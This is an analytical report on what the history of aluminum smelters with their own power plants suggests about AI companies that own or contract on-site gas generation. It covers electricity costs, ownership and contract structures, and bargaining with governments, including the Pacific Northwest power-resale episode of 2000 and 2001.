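# What aluminum smelters with their own power plants suggest about AI companies that own generation

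## How smelters and AI data centers use electricity

Aluminum smelting uses an electric current to separate aluminum from its oxide. It takes so much electricity that for over a century smelter owners have built their own power plants, or persuaded governments and utilities to build plants for them, and have bargained hard over the terms. AI companies are now in a similar position. Their data centers draw as much power as cities, and public grids are slow to connect them. So some of these companies, or the developers who lease them space, are building power plants, mostly gas-fired, beside the data centers.

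A power plant that serves one private customer changes that customer's relations with the state, and the history of aluminum smelters bears on three questions about this change. The first is how much bargaining power the plant gives the company with governments, and how much of that power the company loses once it has invested in one place. The second is how freely the company can choose its jurisdiction, or threaten to choose another. The third is how much public authorities can find out about the site, including its existence, size, purpose and operator. Whether smelters are a useful guide to data centers depends on how similarly the two use electricity.

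### Inside a smelter

A smelter starts with alumina (aluminum oxide), a white powder that refineries extract from bauxite ore. The powder goes into a shallow steel tank with a carbon lining, called a cell or pot, and dissolves in molten salt at about 950°C. A direct current flows from carbon blocks hanging in the salt to the floor of the cell and splits the alumina into aluminum and oxygen. The oxygen combines with the carbon blocks and leaves as carbon dioxide, while the liquid aluminum sinks to the floor, where workers siphon it off.

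A megawatt (MW) measures capacity, the rate at which a power plant can produce electricity or a factory uses it. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the amount of energy one megawatt delivers in one hour. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a million megawatt-hours.

A smelting cell runs at only a little over four volts, but at several hundred thousand amperes. Smelters therefore connect cells in series, often several hundred of them, in a row called a potline, so that the same current passes through each cell. At 400,000 amperes and 4.2 volts, a cell draws about 1.7 MW, so a potline of 300 cells draws about 500 MW, day and night.

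Making aluminum takes three electrons per atom, or about 2.98 million ampere-hours per tonne of metal. At a cell voltage of 4.2 volts, that comes to 12.5 MWh. Real cells need more because some of the metal reacts back into oxide before it is collected. Seo (2026), in *Strategic Loads*, a study for the American energy-security group SAFE, puts the range at 13 to 16 MWh per tonne, and 14 is a fair round number for a modern plant. Published figures differ partly because they count different things. The International Aluminium Institute's *Primary Aluminium Smelting Energy Intensity* includes the conversion from alternating to direct current and the pollution controls, but leaves out casting and the making of carbon blocks, so a site's metered electricity use per tonne will be higher than its reported figure.

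The current also keeps the salt molten. A potline can withstand a short interruption, and some owners are paid to accept one. Gallucci's *US aluminum producers need cheap, clean power* describes an Australian scheme in which the government pays the American producer Alcoa to halt some potlines for about an hour when the grid is under strain. After several hours without power, the salt and metal start to solidify, and crews may have to clear and restart the cells a few at a time. Even a partial failure can disrupt production for months. When the Norwegian producer Norsk Hydro lost power at its Karmøy smelter in 2019, operators took 45 cells out of production to steady the rest. Power had already returned at a lower current, but the company expected to need two to three months to get back to normal, according to Argus Media's *Outage at Hydro Norwegian aluminium plant*.

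### Why the power supply decides the site

Ships can carry alumina and finished metal across oceans cheaply, but electricity is harder to move. It makes up roughly 40% of a smelter's production costs, by Seo's figures. At 14 MWh per tonne, every $10 increase in the price per MWh adds $140 to the cost of a tonne. Seo finds that a new smelter needs decades of power at around $40 per MWh, while the average American industrial customer paid $81 in 2024. For a smelter that makes 600,000 tonnes a year and might cost $4 billion to build, the difference is about $344 million a year.

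Companies therefore built smelters where power was cheap. Alcoa chose Massena, in northern New York, in 1903 for the St. Lawrence River's hydropower, according to *美国制造业最大对手，出现了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) that draws on a Bloomberg report. The article adds that people in the trade call aluminum "solid electricity". By 1980 the United States had 33 smelters, and the Aluminum Association's *Powering up American Aluminum* (2025) attributes their locations to cheap long-term electricity. Smelters closed when power prices rose, and five were still operating in October 2026. The association's paper attributes the closures mainly to electricity deregulation, and also to cheap metal from Russia and China. A trade association has its own reasons to stress power prices, but the arithmetic above is consistent with its explanation.

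A single smelter can also weigh heavily in the power system around it. Tomago, a smelter in the Australian state of New South Wales that Rio Tinto runs, uses 850 MW, which Argus Media puts at 12% of the state's generation. An owner with a load like that negotiates with ministers as well as with utilities. A few companies and utilities turn up in most of the well-documented negotiations:

- Alcan, a Canadian producer that built its own hydroelectric stations in Quebec and British Columbia.
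- Rio Tinto, the British-Australian mining group that bought Alcan in 2007.
- Norsk Hydro, Norway's main producer, in which the Norwegian state holds about a third of the shares.
- Alusuisse, the Swiss company that opened Iceland's first smelter in 1969.
- Landsvirkjun, Iceland's state power company, which sells most of its electricity to heavy industry.
- Hydro-Québec, the utility that belongs to the government of Quebec and supplies smelters there.
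- Emirates Global Aluminium (EGA), the state-owned producer of the United Arab Emirates, which built its smelters beside gas-fired power stations.
- Alba (Aluminium Bahrain), in which Bahrain's sovereign wealth fund holds the majority.

### An AI data center in the same terms

A data center in Hawesville, Kentucky, is taking over the electrical connection of an aluminum smelter that ran from 1969 until 2022. Century Aluminum shut the smelter, citing energy prices, and sold the idle site early in 2026 to TeraWulf, a developer that began in bitcoin mining. The site came with high-voltage lines, a live substation and about 480 MW of available power, according to *Heavy industry competes with AI for grid access* (Plautz, 2026). In July TeraWulf leased the planned data center for 20 years to Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Anthropic's share will be about 400 MW by 2028, according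 to *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky* (Skibell, 2026).

An AI data center is a set of halls full of specialized chips that do the arithmetic to train a model or answer its users. Nearly all the electricity the chips use becomes heat, which cooling equipment has to remove. Sites range from hundreds of megawatts to a gigawatt or more, so the largest match or exceed a big smelter. They are growing much faster than smelters ever did. The record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to *AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks construction by satellite. All AI data centers together had reached about 30 GW by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, roughly what New York State draws at its peak.

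An AI data center needs power around the clock, as a smelter does, but its demand is not constant. When thousands of chips train one model, they compute in step and pause together to exchange results, so the site's draw can fall and rise within seconds. The International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) identifies these swings as the reason batteries are becoming critical equipment at AI sites. The swings also make a private power plant more expensive. The agency calculates that a developer who wants reliable on-site gas power must build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the site demands, or 650 to 850 MW for a 500 MW data center.

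A power cut of several hours threatens a smelter itself because its molten contents can freeze solid, whereas the hardware in an AI data center normally survives. Engineers save a training run at intervals and can resume it from the last saved point, so a short outage loses some work and angers customers. Operators still pay a great deal to avoid outages.

Smelters and AI data centers differ most in their costs. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site, owned by a large American technology company and run on grid power, costs a total of $8.5 million per megawatt per year. The model assumes a power price of $83.40 per MWh, an overhead of 14% for cooling and other equipment, and chips that run at 71% of capacity on average. These assumptions imply a yearly power bill of about $0.59 million per megawatt, or 7% of the total. Raising the price to $115 per MWh, which Seo finds data centers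 can sustain, would add less than 3% to the total yearly cost.

Most of the rest goes on chips, which age quickly. In the same model, the gigawatt site costs about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years and about $7 billion if it lasts seven. The $6 billion difference is ten times the annual electricity bill. A 750,000-tonne smelter, by contrast, can cost $6 billion or more, by the Aluminum Association's estimate, and would draw about 1,200 MW. That is a one-time construction cost of about $5 million per megawatt, which the owner needs decades of cheap power to earn back. Data center chips that sit in a warehouse waiting for a grid connection lose value every month, which largely explains why companies would build a power plant whose electricity costs more than the grid's.

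| | Aluminum smelter | AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Hundreds of MW, and well over 1,000 MW at the largest; nearly constant | Hundreds of MW to a gigawatt or more; round the clock, with fast swings |
| Electricity's share of cost | About 40% | About 7% |
| Life of equipment | 50 to 100 years for the plant | Perhaps 3 to 7 years for the chips, longer for the building |
| Jobs per megawatt | Higher | A fraction of the smelter's |
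| Ease of moving | Very low; a new smelter takes most of a decade | Low for the building, higher for the chips; a new site can take under two years |

There is little evidence comparing jobs at smelters and data centers. Kentucky officials had hoped that Century would replace the Hawesville smelter with a new one in the state. Century chose Oklahoma, and Plautz reports that the data center should bring only a fraction of the jobs. TeraWulf promises short-term construction work and some permanent skilled positions. Nobody in the dispute has given a number of jobs per megawatt, but a smelter almost certainly provides more, since it needs crews on every shift to tend the cells, while servers mostly run unattended.

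Moving is more complicated than the table suggests. A smelter takes in nearly two tonnes of alumina for each tonne of metal it ships, so it needs a port or a railway as well as power. A data center sends its output through a fiber-optic cable, and a model trained in one country can serve users in another the same day. Developers could in theory build almost anywhere, but they want sites that already have a large electrical connection. Such sites are scarce, so developers are buying old smelters. At Massena, where Alcoa closed its eastern plant in 2014, a bitcoin company now occupies the site and plans a data center of up to 635 MW. The existing equipment can supply 435 MW of that, and the company has applied for the other 200 MW, 凤凰网 reports.

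### Ways of supplying a large site

A smelter or data center can buy electricity from the local utility, and the IEA finds that most data centers would prefer a grid connection. The most relevant alternative here is captive power, which is electricity from a plant that exists mainly to serve one industrial user, whether or not that user owns it. Smelters have long relied on it. In 1980, according to the Aluminum Association, American smelters generated 23% of their electricity, got 48% from federal and state power agencies, and covered the remaining 29% with long-term purchases from private utilities and local cooperatives. Captive power is still widespread. Wood Mackenzie's *How aluminium smelters are weathering energy market volatility* reports that 53% of producers are exposed to fossil fuel prices through dedicated power plants, while 7% are exposed to power markets.

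A behind-the-meter power plant sits on the customer's side of the utility meter, which marks the boundary between the public grid and the customer's premises, so it can supply the site without sending electricity through the grid. Such a site often keeps a grid connection for backup or to sell surplus power. An off-grid site has its own plant and no grid connection. The distinction matters to regulators because a connected site has to deal with a utility, which will know roughly how much power the site might draw, while an off-grid site may not deal with a utility.

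A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract to buy a plant's electricity at an agreed price or price formula. Gallucci notes that smelters in Quebec often pay a price that rises and falls with the price of aluminum. The Aluminum Association says a new smelter needs at least 20 years of power at or below $40 per MWh, while Estibill Zalaquett, Gelsomino and Patel write in *Can America smelt again?* that data centers often accept higher rates and shorter terms. Anthropic's 20-year lease at Hawesville shows that AI companies sometimes commit for that long, at least for the building.

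A power purchase agreement can be purely financial. According to the IEA, technology companies signed around 40% of all corporate agreements for renewable power in 2025, but many of their servers run on whatever the local grid delivers, and the contracted wind farm may be hundreds of miles away. Other agreements tie a plant to a single customer almost as firmly as ownership would. A hydroelectric station contracted to supply nearly all its output to one smelter for decades is captive power, even if the smelter's owner holds no share in the dam.

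## Establish who owns the plant and who controls its output

When a smelter closes, a company that owns its dam can keep selling electricity, but one that only signed a long contract may have to keep paying for power it no longer needs. News reports about AI companies "building power plants" often don't distinguish between owning a plant and contracting for its power, so an official who wants to learn from the smelters first has to find out which arrangement a company has.

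### Four questions about any plant

- Who holds title to the plant? The owner can sell it or borrow against it, and still has it if the customer leaves.
- Who operates it? The operator decides each day how much to generate and when to shut down for repairs, and usually has to answer for breaches of the permit.
- Who must buy the electricity, and for how long? Many long contracts are take-or-pay, which means the buyer pays for the agreed power whether or not it uses it. A buyer on those terms carries much of an owner's risk without owning anything.
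- Who may redirect or resell the output? Whoever can send the power to the grid or to another customer has something to fall back on if the original customer's demand drops.

Four examples show who can own a smelter's power supply and control its output. Alcan owned and ran its hydroelectric stations in Quebec, used most of the electricity in its own smelters and could sell the surplus. Landsvirkjun built, owned and ran Iceland's Búrfell station largely to supply Alusuisse, which committed to buying power for decades. Landsvirkjun decided where any spare power went. In Bahrain, the state-controlled company Alba owns and runs gas-fired stations beside its smelter, uses the power and decides what to do with any surplus. A smelter that buys from Hydro-Québec's general system owns no part of the dams and has a claim on their output only while its contract lasts.

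The wording of a contract can mislead a reader about who generates the power. The *Amended and Restated Power Purchase Agreement* (2026), a private contract in the Utah Public Service Commission's public files, covers a data center at Eagle Mountain. The buyer "desires to self-generate" enough energy for the site, according to the opening clause, but it buys that energy from a separate company. This makes the data center closer to Alusuisse than to Alcan, despite the opening clause.

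### What each AI company owns and what it rents

Much of the public evidence about AI power plants comes from Cleanview, an American firm that tracks power projects and sells the data. Michael Thomas reviewed hundreds of permits, securities filings, utility filings and press releases for the June 2026 edition of its survey, *Bypassing the Grid*, and checked each site against high-resolution satellite images. Air permits were especially useful because they often list the turbine models a developer plans to install, which press releases usually omit. The table gives his figures for the best-known sites.

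| Site | Gas plant | Who supplies the power | What the AI company has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 and 2, near Memphis | 1,498 MW operating by mid-2026 | xAI itself | Turbines, some bought and some leased |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 360 MW operating since January 2026; about 1,000 MW planned | Crusoe, a data center developer | OpenAI has the use of the computing |
| Socrates South and North, New Albany, Ohio | 400 MW, due in the third quarter of 2026 | Williams, a gas pipeline company | Meta has the data center and a power contract |
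| Bowling Green, Ohio | 350 MW, due in summer 2027 | Williams | Meta has the data center and a ten-year power contract |
| Stargate Frontier, Texas | 2,580 MW, mostly due in 2027 or later | VoltaGrid, a generator company | Oracle has a power contract; OpenAI has the use of the computing |

xAI, which became part of SpaceX in February 2026, is the closest to Alcan. It began trucking in mobile gas generators in June 2024 and switched on its first cluster of chips by early September. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* counts nearly 60 turbines at the two sites and describes them as "bought or leased", without dividing the total. Even the clearest case of an AI lab (a company that trains the most capable models) with its own plant is therefore partly a rental. xAI also ran some of the turbines without permits, and the court cases continue.

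SpaceX can redirect that power without selling any electricity, because it can rent out the chips. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to take more than 300 MW of computing capacity at Colossus 1. xAI built the site to train its own models, and it now runs a competitor's. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, cites SpaceX's prospectus for the terms, which are $1.25 billion a month for capacity at two clusters until May 2029, with either side free to cancel on 90 days' notice. Officials who ask about resale should ask about computing as well as electricity.

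Crusoe ordered the turbines for Abilene, ten in December 2024 and 19 more in June 2025. Oracle leases the buildings and sells the computing to OpenAI, so two layers of contracts separate OpenAI from the generators. VoltaGrid's agreement with Oracle dates from October 2025 and covers 2.3 GW across Oracle's Texas data centers. That is less than the rated capacity of the 620 engines planned for Frontier alone, probably because a plant of this kind includes spare engines. In Ohio, Williams supplies Meta under an energy service agreement, in which the supplier normally owns the equipment and the customer pays for the power.

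Google has gone furthest toward buying the expertise to build plants. In December 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, agreed to pay $4.75 billion, plus debt, for Intersect, a developer of power plants and data center sites. The deal included Intersect's staff and a set of projects in development or under construction, but Intersect's earlier investors kept its operating plants in Texas and California. At the Goodnight campus in Texas, Google is a customer of Crusoe, which plans a 933 MW gas plant there. Google has confirmed the partnership but, according to Thomas, has not publicly committed to buy the plant's output.

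Thomas (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Amazon had acquired the GW Ranch site in West Texas, where another developer had obtained a permit for a very large gas plant, and planned to buy power from that plant. Amazon therefore owns the land and the data center but will be a customer for the electricity. Capacity figures also need checking, because the project's 35 turbines are rated at 7.65 GW while the permit describes a delivered output of 5 GW.

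By June, OpenAI and Anthropic had together signed leases for more than 10 GW of behind-the-meter power, Thomas found. Anthropic's position is easier to examine because the company filed to go public in October. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a newer program, Anthropic Direct, in which partners secure the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, and Anthropic leases the computing it needs from them. One such partner, Theseus Infrastructure, is owned by funds run by Macquarie and by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, and will build sites with Anthropic as the main tenant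 (Macquarie, 2026).

These commitments vary widely in length. The SpaceX deal can end in 90 days. At the Monarch campus in West Virginia, whose developers plan to run it entirely off-grid on gas engines, Anthropic is renting about 460 MW of computing for six years at a cost of $45 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Secures 460 MW at Nscale Campus in $45 Billion Deal*. Some of its dedicated power and data center arrangements run for 20 years. Global Data Center Hub reports that their terms include yearly price increases, take-or-pay payments for the computing, and fuel costs that pass through to Anthropic without a cap. Anthropic would therefore pay more if gas prices rose, even though it owns no turbines at those sites. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a landlord's own power contract.

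Anthropic may soon own generators. In late September it took over orders for 1.7 GW of heavy-duty Caterpillar gas generators from OnePWR Solutions, a Texas equipment supplier, for $3.4 billion, according to a Financial Times report that Hong (2026) summarizes in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*. The machines should become available within two years. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026) reports that the notice from OnePWR's financial adviser describes the buyer only as an AI lab, and that Anthropic did not acquire OnePWR itself. If the generators arrive and Anthropic keeps them, it will own more capacity than xAI had running in mid-2026.

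On-site gas still accounts for only a quarter of the power at Anthropic's contracted sites, about 2.5 GW, according to *How AI is powered* (2026), a study by the Better Data Center Project, which tracks data center pollution. The rest comes from the grid, where Anthropic has promised to pay the full cost of the upgrades needed to connect its data centers.

Among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, only xAI clearly runs a large plant with turbines that it at least partly owns. Google has bought into a developer, Anthropic has machines on order, and OpenAI rents. Most of the industry is therefore better described as renting captive power than as owning generation, and this affects which smelter cases apply. Alcan's experience with its own dams is relevant to xAI, and perhaps later to Google and Anthropic. Iceland's experience, in which one buyer signed for a plant that somebody else built, is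 relevant to many more sites. But the seller in Iceland was a state company, while in Ohio and Texas it is usually a private firm, so the government takes no part in setting the price. The permit may also name a developer or a pipeline company, in which case its conditions bind the lab only if the lab has signed something too.

### How much of the planned capacity exists

The first edition of Cleanview's survey, *Bypassing the Grid*, came out at the start of February 2026 and found 46 American data centers that planned 56 GW of their own generation. That was about 30% of all planned US data center capacity at the time (Marshall 2026, *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas*). Developers often pursue several projects while intending to build only one, so Cleanview looked for equipment orders and found them at about two-thirds of the sites. The total reached about 90 GW at 59 data centers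 by June, 97 GW in August (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom*), and more than 115 GW by late October.

Most of this capacity exists only on paper. The June survey sorted the projects by how far each had got:

| Status in June 2026 | Projects | Capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | 4 | 1,990 MW | 2.2% |
| Under construction | 6 | 1,094 MW | 1.2% |
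| Permitted | 16 | 32,476 MW | 36% |
| Announced | 33 | 53,291 MW | 60% |

xAI accounted for three-quarters of the operating capacity. The rest was Abilene and a 132 MW plant that Vantage, another developer, runs in Sterling, Virginia.

By October the operating total had risen to 4.9 GW, with 15.8 GW under construction, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). These numbers are hard to reconcile with Cleanview's own summary, *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026), which reports that operating capacity had nearly doubled since the June report and that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. Those increases would give about 4 GW of each. The most likely explanation is that Cleanview changed its counting method. In October it replaced its periodic report with a live tracker that records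 the status of each generating unit, and it now counts gas plants instead of data centers.

The June survey used "under construction" in two ways. The 1,094 MW in its table referred to power plants. A separate forecast in the survey put about 7.8 GW of projects under construction, but there the phrase referred to the whole data center. At Frontier, for example, satellite images showed buildings going up but no generating equipment.

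Some of the doubts were nonetheless out of date by October. In June Thomas expected about 3 GW to be running by the end of 2026 and 5 to 13 GW by the end of 2027, depending on delays. Operating capacity in October was already close to 5 GW, the low end of the 2027 range, though recounting may explain some of the increase. One of the additions, a large set of gas engines at West Jordan, Utah, started up with almost no press coverage.

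Some large announced projects still look doubtful. Fermi America, a Texas developer, said its Project Matador was under construction when satellite images had shown no noticeable activity for months. Cleanview explains that the project had no tenant and could not raise the money to build without one. Better Data Center Project counts 177 GW of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centers, 50% more than Cleanview's October total. Because these estimates differ so much, figures for operating and under-construction capacity are a better basis for policy than any grand total.

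### Why companies build on site

The main reason is the wait for a grid connection, which can take seven years in northern Virginia, according to Thomas. The utility AEP Ohio stopped signing new data center agreements in March 2023 to study some 30,000 MW of expected demand. It resumed in July 2025 under new rules that required data centers to pay for 12 years for at least 85% of the capacity they request. In Texas, requests from large customers to the grid operator rose from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW in November 2025.

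Waiting is expensive for a company that already has customers. Thomas estimates that an AI data center can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, and one contract falls in that range. In September 2025, Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius, which rents out AI computing, $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW in Vineland, New Jersey, or $11.6 million per megawatt per year. A developer with a contract like that can afford to burn extra gas.

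Many burn extra gas because the most efficient machines are hard to get. Utilities normally generate steady power with large combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat from a gas turbine to make steam that drives a second turbine. Buyers of the largest units may have to wait until the early 2030s, and only one project in the June survey planned to use heavy-duty turbines on site. The others were turning to truck-mounted generators, piston engines, fuel cells and turbines derived from aircraft engines. GE Vernova says it can install one of its trailer-mounted models in 14 days. Small units also make a site easier to keep running, because losing one of twenty 20 MW machines matters much less than losing a single 400 MW turbine.

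xAI's example probably encouraged the rest. Its first Memphis site took about four months from groundwork to power, and 92% of the capacity in the June survey was announced in 2025 or later. Musfika Mishi of the consultancy BloombergNEF also calls speed the biggest motive, as Newsroom America reports. None of these explanations requires a company to want independence from the state. A lab may gain some independence anyway, but the desire to start earlier is enough to explain why it builds.

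### Whether the plants are only stopgaps

If companies build these plants for speed, many of the plants may lose their main purpose when the grid connection arrives. Several companies are planning for that connection. Vantage has run its Virginia site entirely on its own turbines since September 2025 and intends to connect to the grid later. At El Paso, Meta will run on 366 MW of gas generators for five years, and then the local utility will probably seek to connect them to its own system. According to Thomas, Amazon says it designed GW Ranch to move to grid service "as interconnection timelines allow". Even the Bowling Green plant, which Williams is building with no grid connection, is within a few hundred feet of a large utility substation.

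On this view, private generation is a temporary response to a queue, and officials would be overreacting if they treated it as a lasting change in the balance of power. Practical problems at the sites also support this view. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) describes local opposition and doubts about reliability. Veteran energy developers told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that investors were putting billions into off-grid plants before anyone had solved key engineering problems, and the paper notes that gas plants are typically down for a third or more of the year. Permits also cause delays. Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for the Vineland plant, and seven of its nine planned deliveries to Microsoft depend on that plant. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline meant for Project Jupiter, an OpenAI and Oracle site.

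The stopgap view fits plants that are waiting for a grid connection. It fits less well where contracts run for 20 years, as some of Anthropic's do, or where developers plan no utility connection, as at Monarch and at a Utah campus that Joule Capital Partners wants to expand to 12 GW. A plant with 20 years of guaranteed payments can outlast the shortage that prompted it, which is why Mishi warns of "fossil fuel lock-in."

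A grid connection also changes who can use the plant, and for what. At Abilene the turbines should become backup once the connection has proved reliable, so Crusoe would keep them mainly to protect its tenant against outages. At El Paso they could end up serving the utility's other customers. An official reviewing a new site can ask for the clause that covers this change, which should show whether the owner may sell to the grid, whether the data center must keep paying, and whether anyone has to shut the plant down.

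## Calculate what the electricity is worth, inside the plant and outside it

The right to resell electricity has value only if an outside buyer would pay more for the electricity than the company earns by using it. An official can estimate both amounts from public figures. The comparison shows how expensive power can get before a company leaves, what kind of offer would attract it, and how much it could make by shutting down and selling its power.

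### The price at which a smelter stops

London aluminum futures were $2,838.50 a tonne on December 1, according to 每日经济新闻's *伦敦基本金属多数上涨，LME期锡涨1.84%* (2026). A modern smelter uses about 14 MWh per tonne, so each megawatt-hour produces roughly $203 of metal. At $40 per MWh, the electricity for a tonne costs $560, about a fifth of the metal price. At $81, the average American industrial price in 2024, it costs $1,134, or 40%.

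The rest of the metal price has to cover alumina, carbon blocks, wages and maintenance. These costs vary from smelter to smelter, but Seo's figure of 40% for electricity's share of costs allows a rough estimate. If that share applies at a power price of $81, a tonne costs about $2,835 in total, and everything except electricity costs about $1,700. The break-even power price is then:

($2,838.50 − $1,700) ÷ 14 MWh ≈ $81 per MWh

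In Compute Heat Rate's *Who Gets the Megawatt?*, Hans Royal, who studies how much data centers can afford to pay for power, gives a similar limit of roughly $60 to $80 a megawatt-hour. Both figures are approximate, and a smelter's limit rises by $10 for every $140 increase in the price of a tonne of aluminum.

Owners don't shut a smelter as soon as the power price crosses this line, because restarting is expensive. *Power trumps tariffs as another US aluminum smelter shuts* (Home, 2026) reports that restarting Alcoa's idle 54,000-tonne line in Indiana would cost around $100 million and take a couple of years. Owners will therefore run a smelter at a loss for some months in the hope of better prices, and once they have closed it, they won't reopen it for a small improvement in prices.

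### What a megawatt-hour earns in an AI data center

Thomas estimates AI revenue at $10 million to $12 million per megawatt per year. Divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, that is about $1,140 to $1,370 per MWh.

Microsoft's five-year, $17.4 billion contract with Nebius for 300 MW at Vineland falls inside this range, at about $1,320 per MWh. Microsoft owes the full sum only if Nebius delivers all the capacity, according to Nebius' *Commercial Agreement with Microsoft*. The figure is approximate because cooling adds to the site's electricity use, while chips running below full power reduce it.

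| Power price per MWh | Cost per tonne of aluminum | Share of the metal price | Share of revenue under the Microsoft contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $560 | 20% | 3% |
| $81 | $1,134 | 40% | 6% |
| $115 | $1,610 | 57% | 9% |
| $200 | $2,800 | 99% | 15% |

Revenue overstates what an AI company can pay for electricity, because most of it goes to chips. In Epoch AI's model, a site's full cost is $8.5 million per megawatt per year, of which about $7.9 million is for things other than electricity. Subtracting that $7.9 million from the $11.6 million that Microsoft pays leaves $3.7 million, so the project could pay more than $400 per MWh for power before losing money. That is about five times the smelter's limit. Once the company has bought the chips, their cost is sunk, so it makes sense to keep running them at even higher power prices.

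Nebius seems to be using some of this room. In May 2026 it signed a ten-year agreement with Bloom Energy, a maker of gas-fed fuel cells, worth up to $2.6 billion in service fees for about 250 MW of guaranteed output. Thomas thinks the equipment is probably for Vineland. The full fee comes to about $119 per guaranteed megawatt-hour, and Nebius would still have to buy the gas. According to S&P Global (2026), Alcoa's finance chief, Molly Beerman, says smelters look for power at $30 to $40 per megawatt-hour while data centers pay more than $100.

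### Why speed attracts AI companies more than a discount

If a government offered a 300 MW site electricity for $40 per MWh less than the going rate, the discount would be worth about $105 million a year at full use. A smelter there would save $560 per tonne of aluminum, which could decide whether it gets built. For an AI company with Microsoft's contract, the same discount would be worth 3% of revenue.

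Suppose the government can instead connect the site a month earlier. The contract pays an average of $290 million a month, so the extra month brings in as much as the discount would save in nearly three years. This somewhat overstates the gain, because revenue isn't profit and a late start may only postpone income. But the chips lose value while they sit idle, and customers may go elsewhere.

The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026) reports that about $6.96 billion of the contract, or 40%, consists of upfront payments. These payments appear to depend on Nebius reaching deployment milestones, so a delay in getting power could also hold up the cash that helps pay for the chips.

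Events at Vineland, New Jersey, suggest that developers will risk penalties to start earlier. DataOne, which is building a data center there, applied for a permit to run more than 30 large gas engines, but withdrew the application in May 2026 after the state found it deficient. By then the site was already using truck-sized gas generators without permits, the first of them apparently since October 2025, based on maintenance logs (Simon 2026, *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law’*). In September, New Jersey fined DataOne $1.07 million for 62 generators and gave it 45 days to apply for and obtain permits, during which the generators could keep running (Simon 2026, *New Jersey says DataOne’s 62 generators are illegal*).

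At full capacity the Microsoft contract would bring in $9.5 million a day, so the fine equals less than three hours of revenue. The site was only partly finished, but even at a tenth of capacity it would bring in that amount in just over a day. The fine may matter more than this comparison suggests, because it falls on DataOne while the revenue goes to Nebius. DataOne disputes the state's finding.

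An early connection therefore attracts an AI company much more than cheap power does. A government that can offer an early connection has little reason to add a discount, and can ask for a lot in return.

### If AI revenue falls

This argument depends on AI companies continuing to earn what they earn now. If revenue per megawatt fell by 27%, from $11.6 million to $8.5 million, it would only just cover the full cost in Epoch AI's model. At the bottom of Thomas's range, a 15% fall would be enough. If the chips last only three years, the yearly cost in Epoch AI's model is about $13 million per megawatt, which is more than Microsoft pays.

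Cheap electricity would not rescue such a project. On the Vineland figures, free power would only raise the break-even fall from 27% to 32%. A government would therefore gain very little by offering a large subsidy to save a planned data center in a downturn.

Existing sites would respond differently because their owners have already paid for the chips, so running them is worthwhile as long as revenue covers electricity and other daily costs. Royal estimates that even the least valuable AI work, routine answers from ordinary models, can cover a power price of about $250 per MWh, three times the smelter's limit. His figures for the most valuable work reach tens of thousands of dollars per MWh, far more than the Microsoft contract pays, so his lowest figure is safer to use.

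A fall in AI revenue would probably stop new construction long before it shut existing sites, so the main risk for an official is a half-built project or a gas plant whose intended customer never arrives. Rising power prices are a smaller risk to an AI site than to a smelter, which they can close even after decades of operation.

### When smelters sold their electricity instead of metal

A smelter with a low contract price can profit from high market prices if its contract allows it to resell electricity. It should then compare the market price with what the electricity earns in the potline, regardless of the contract price. Using the figures above, a smelter that buys at $30 and could sell at $150 is better off closing and selling its electricity, even though it makes a profit on every tonne of aluminum.

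This happened in the Pacific Northwest in 2000 and 2001. The Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells electricity from the Columbia River dams, had long supplied the region's aluminum smelters. In the mid-1990s, when electricity was cheap on the open market and the smelters were threatening to leave, Bonneville gave them contracts that let them resell electricity they didn't use. A drought and the California power crisis then pushed wholesale prices to unexpectedly high levels.

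In December 2000, Kaiser Aluminum was paying about $22.50 per MWh for electricity at its Mead smelter, near Spokane. It shut the smelter down and sold the electricity for about $550 per MWh. At that price, the 14 MWh needed to make a tonne of aluminum was worth $7,700, while the metal sold for about $1,550. Kaiser gained nearly $400 million from power sales in 2000 and 2001. Other owners did the same, and by the summer of 2001 almost all of the region's ten smelters had stopped.

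The shutdowns did some good because the region was short of electricity, and every idle potline left more for homes and hospitals. The dispute was about who should get the money. Critics, including members of Congress from the Northwest, argued that the companies were collecting a windfall on power from public dams while other customers faced higher bills and smelter workers lost their jobs. Bonneville urged the companies to spend the proceeds on wages for idle workers and on new power plants. Some did, and Kaiser drew much of the criticism for doing too little.

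For the contracts that began in October 2001, Bonneville had promised about 3,000 MW more than its own system could reliably supply. Buying the difference at market prices might have raised its rates by 250% or more. Instead, it paid utilities and smelters to use less power and asked the smelters to stay closed for up to two years. Its rates rose by 46%. The new contracts gave the smelters about half as much power as before and removed most of their ability to profit from reselling it. When Bonneville later replaced some deliveries to smelters with cash payments, public utilities challenged the arrangement, and a federal appeals court ruled against Bonneville in 2008.

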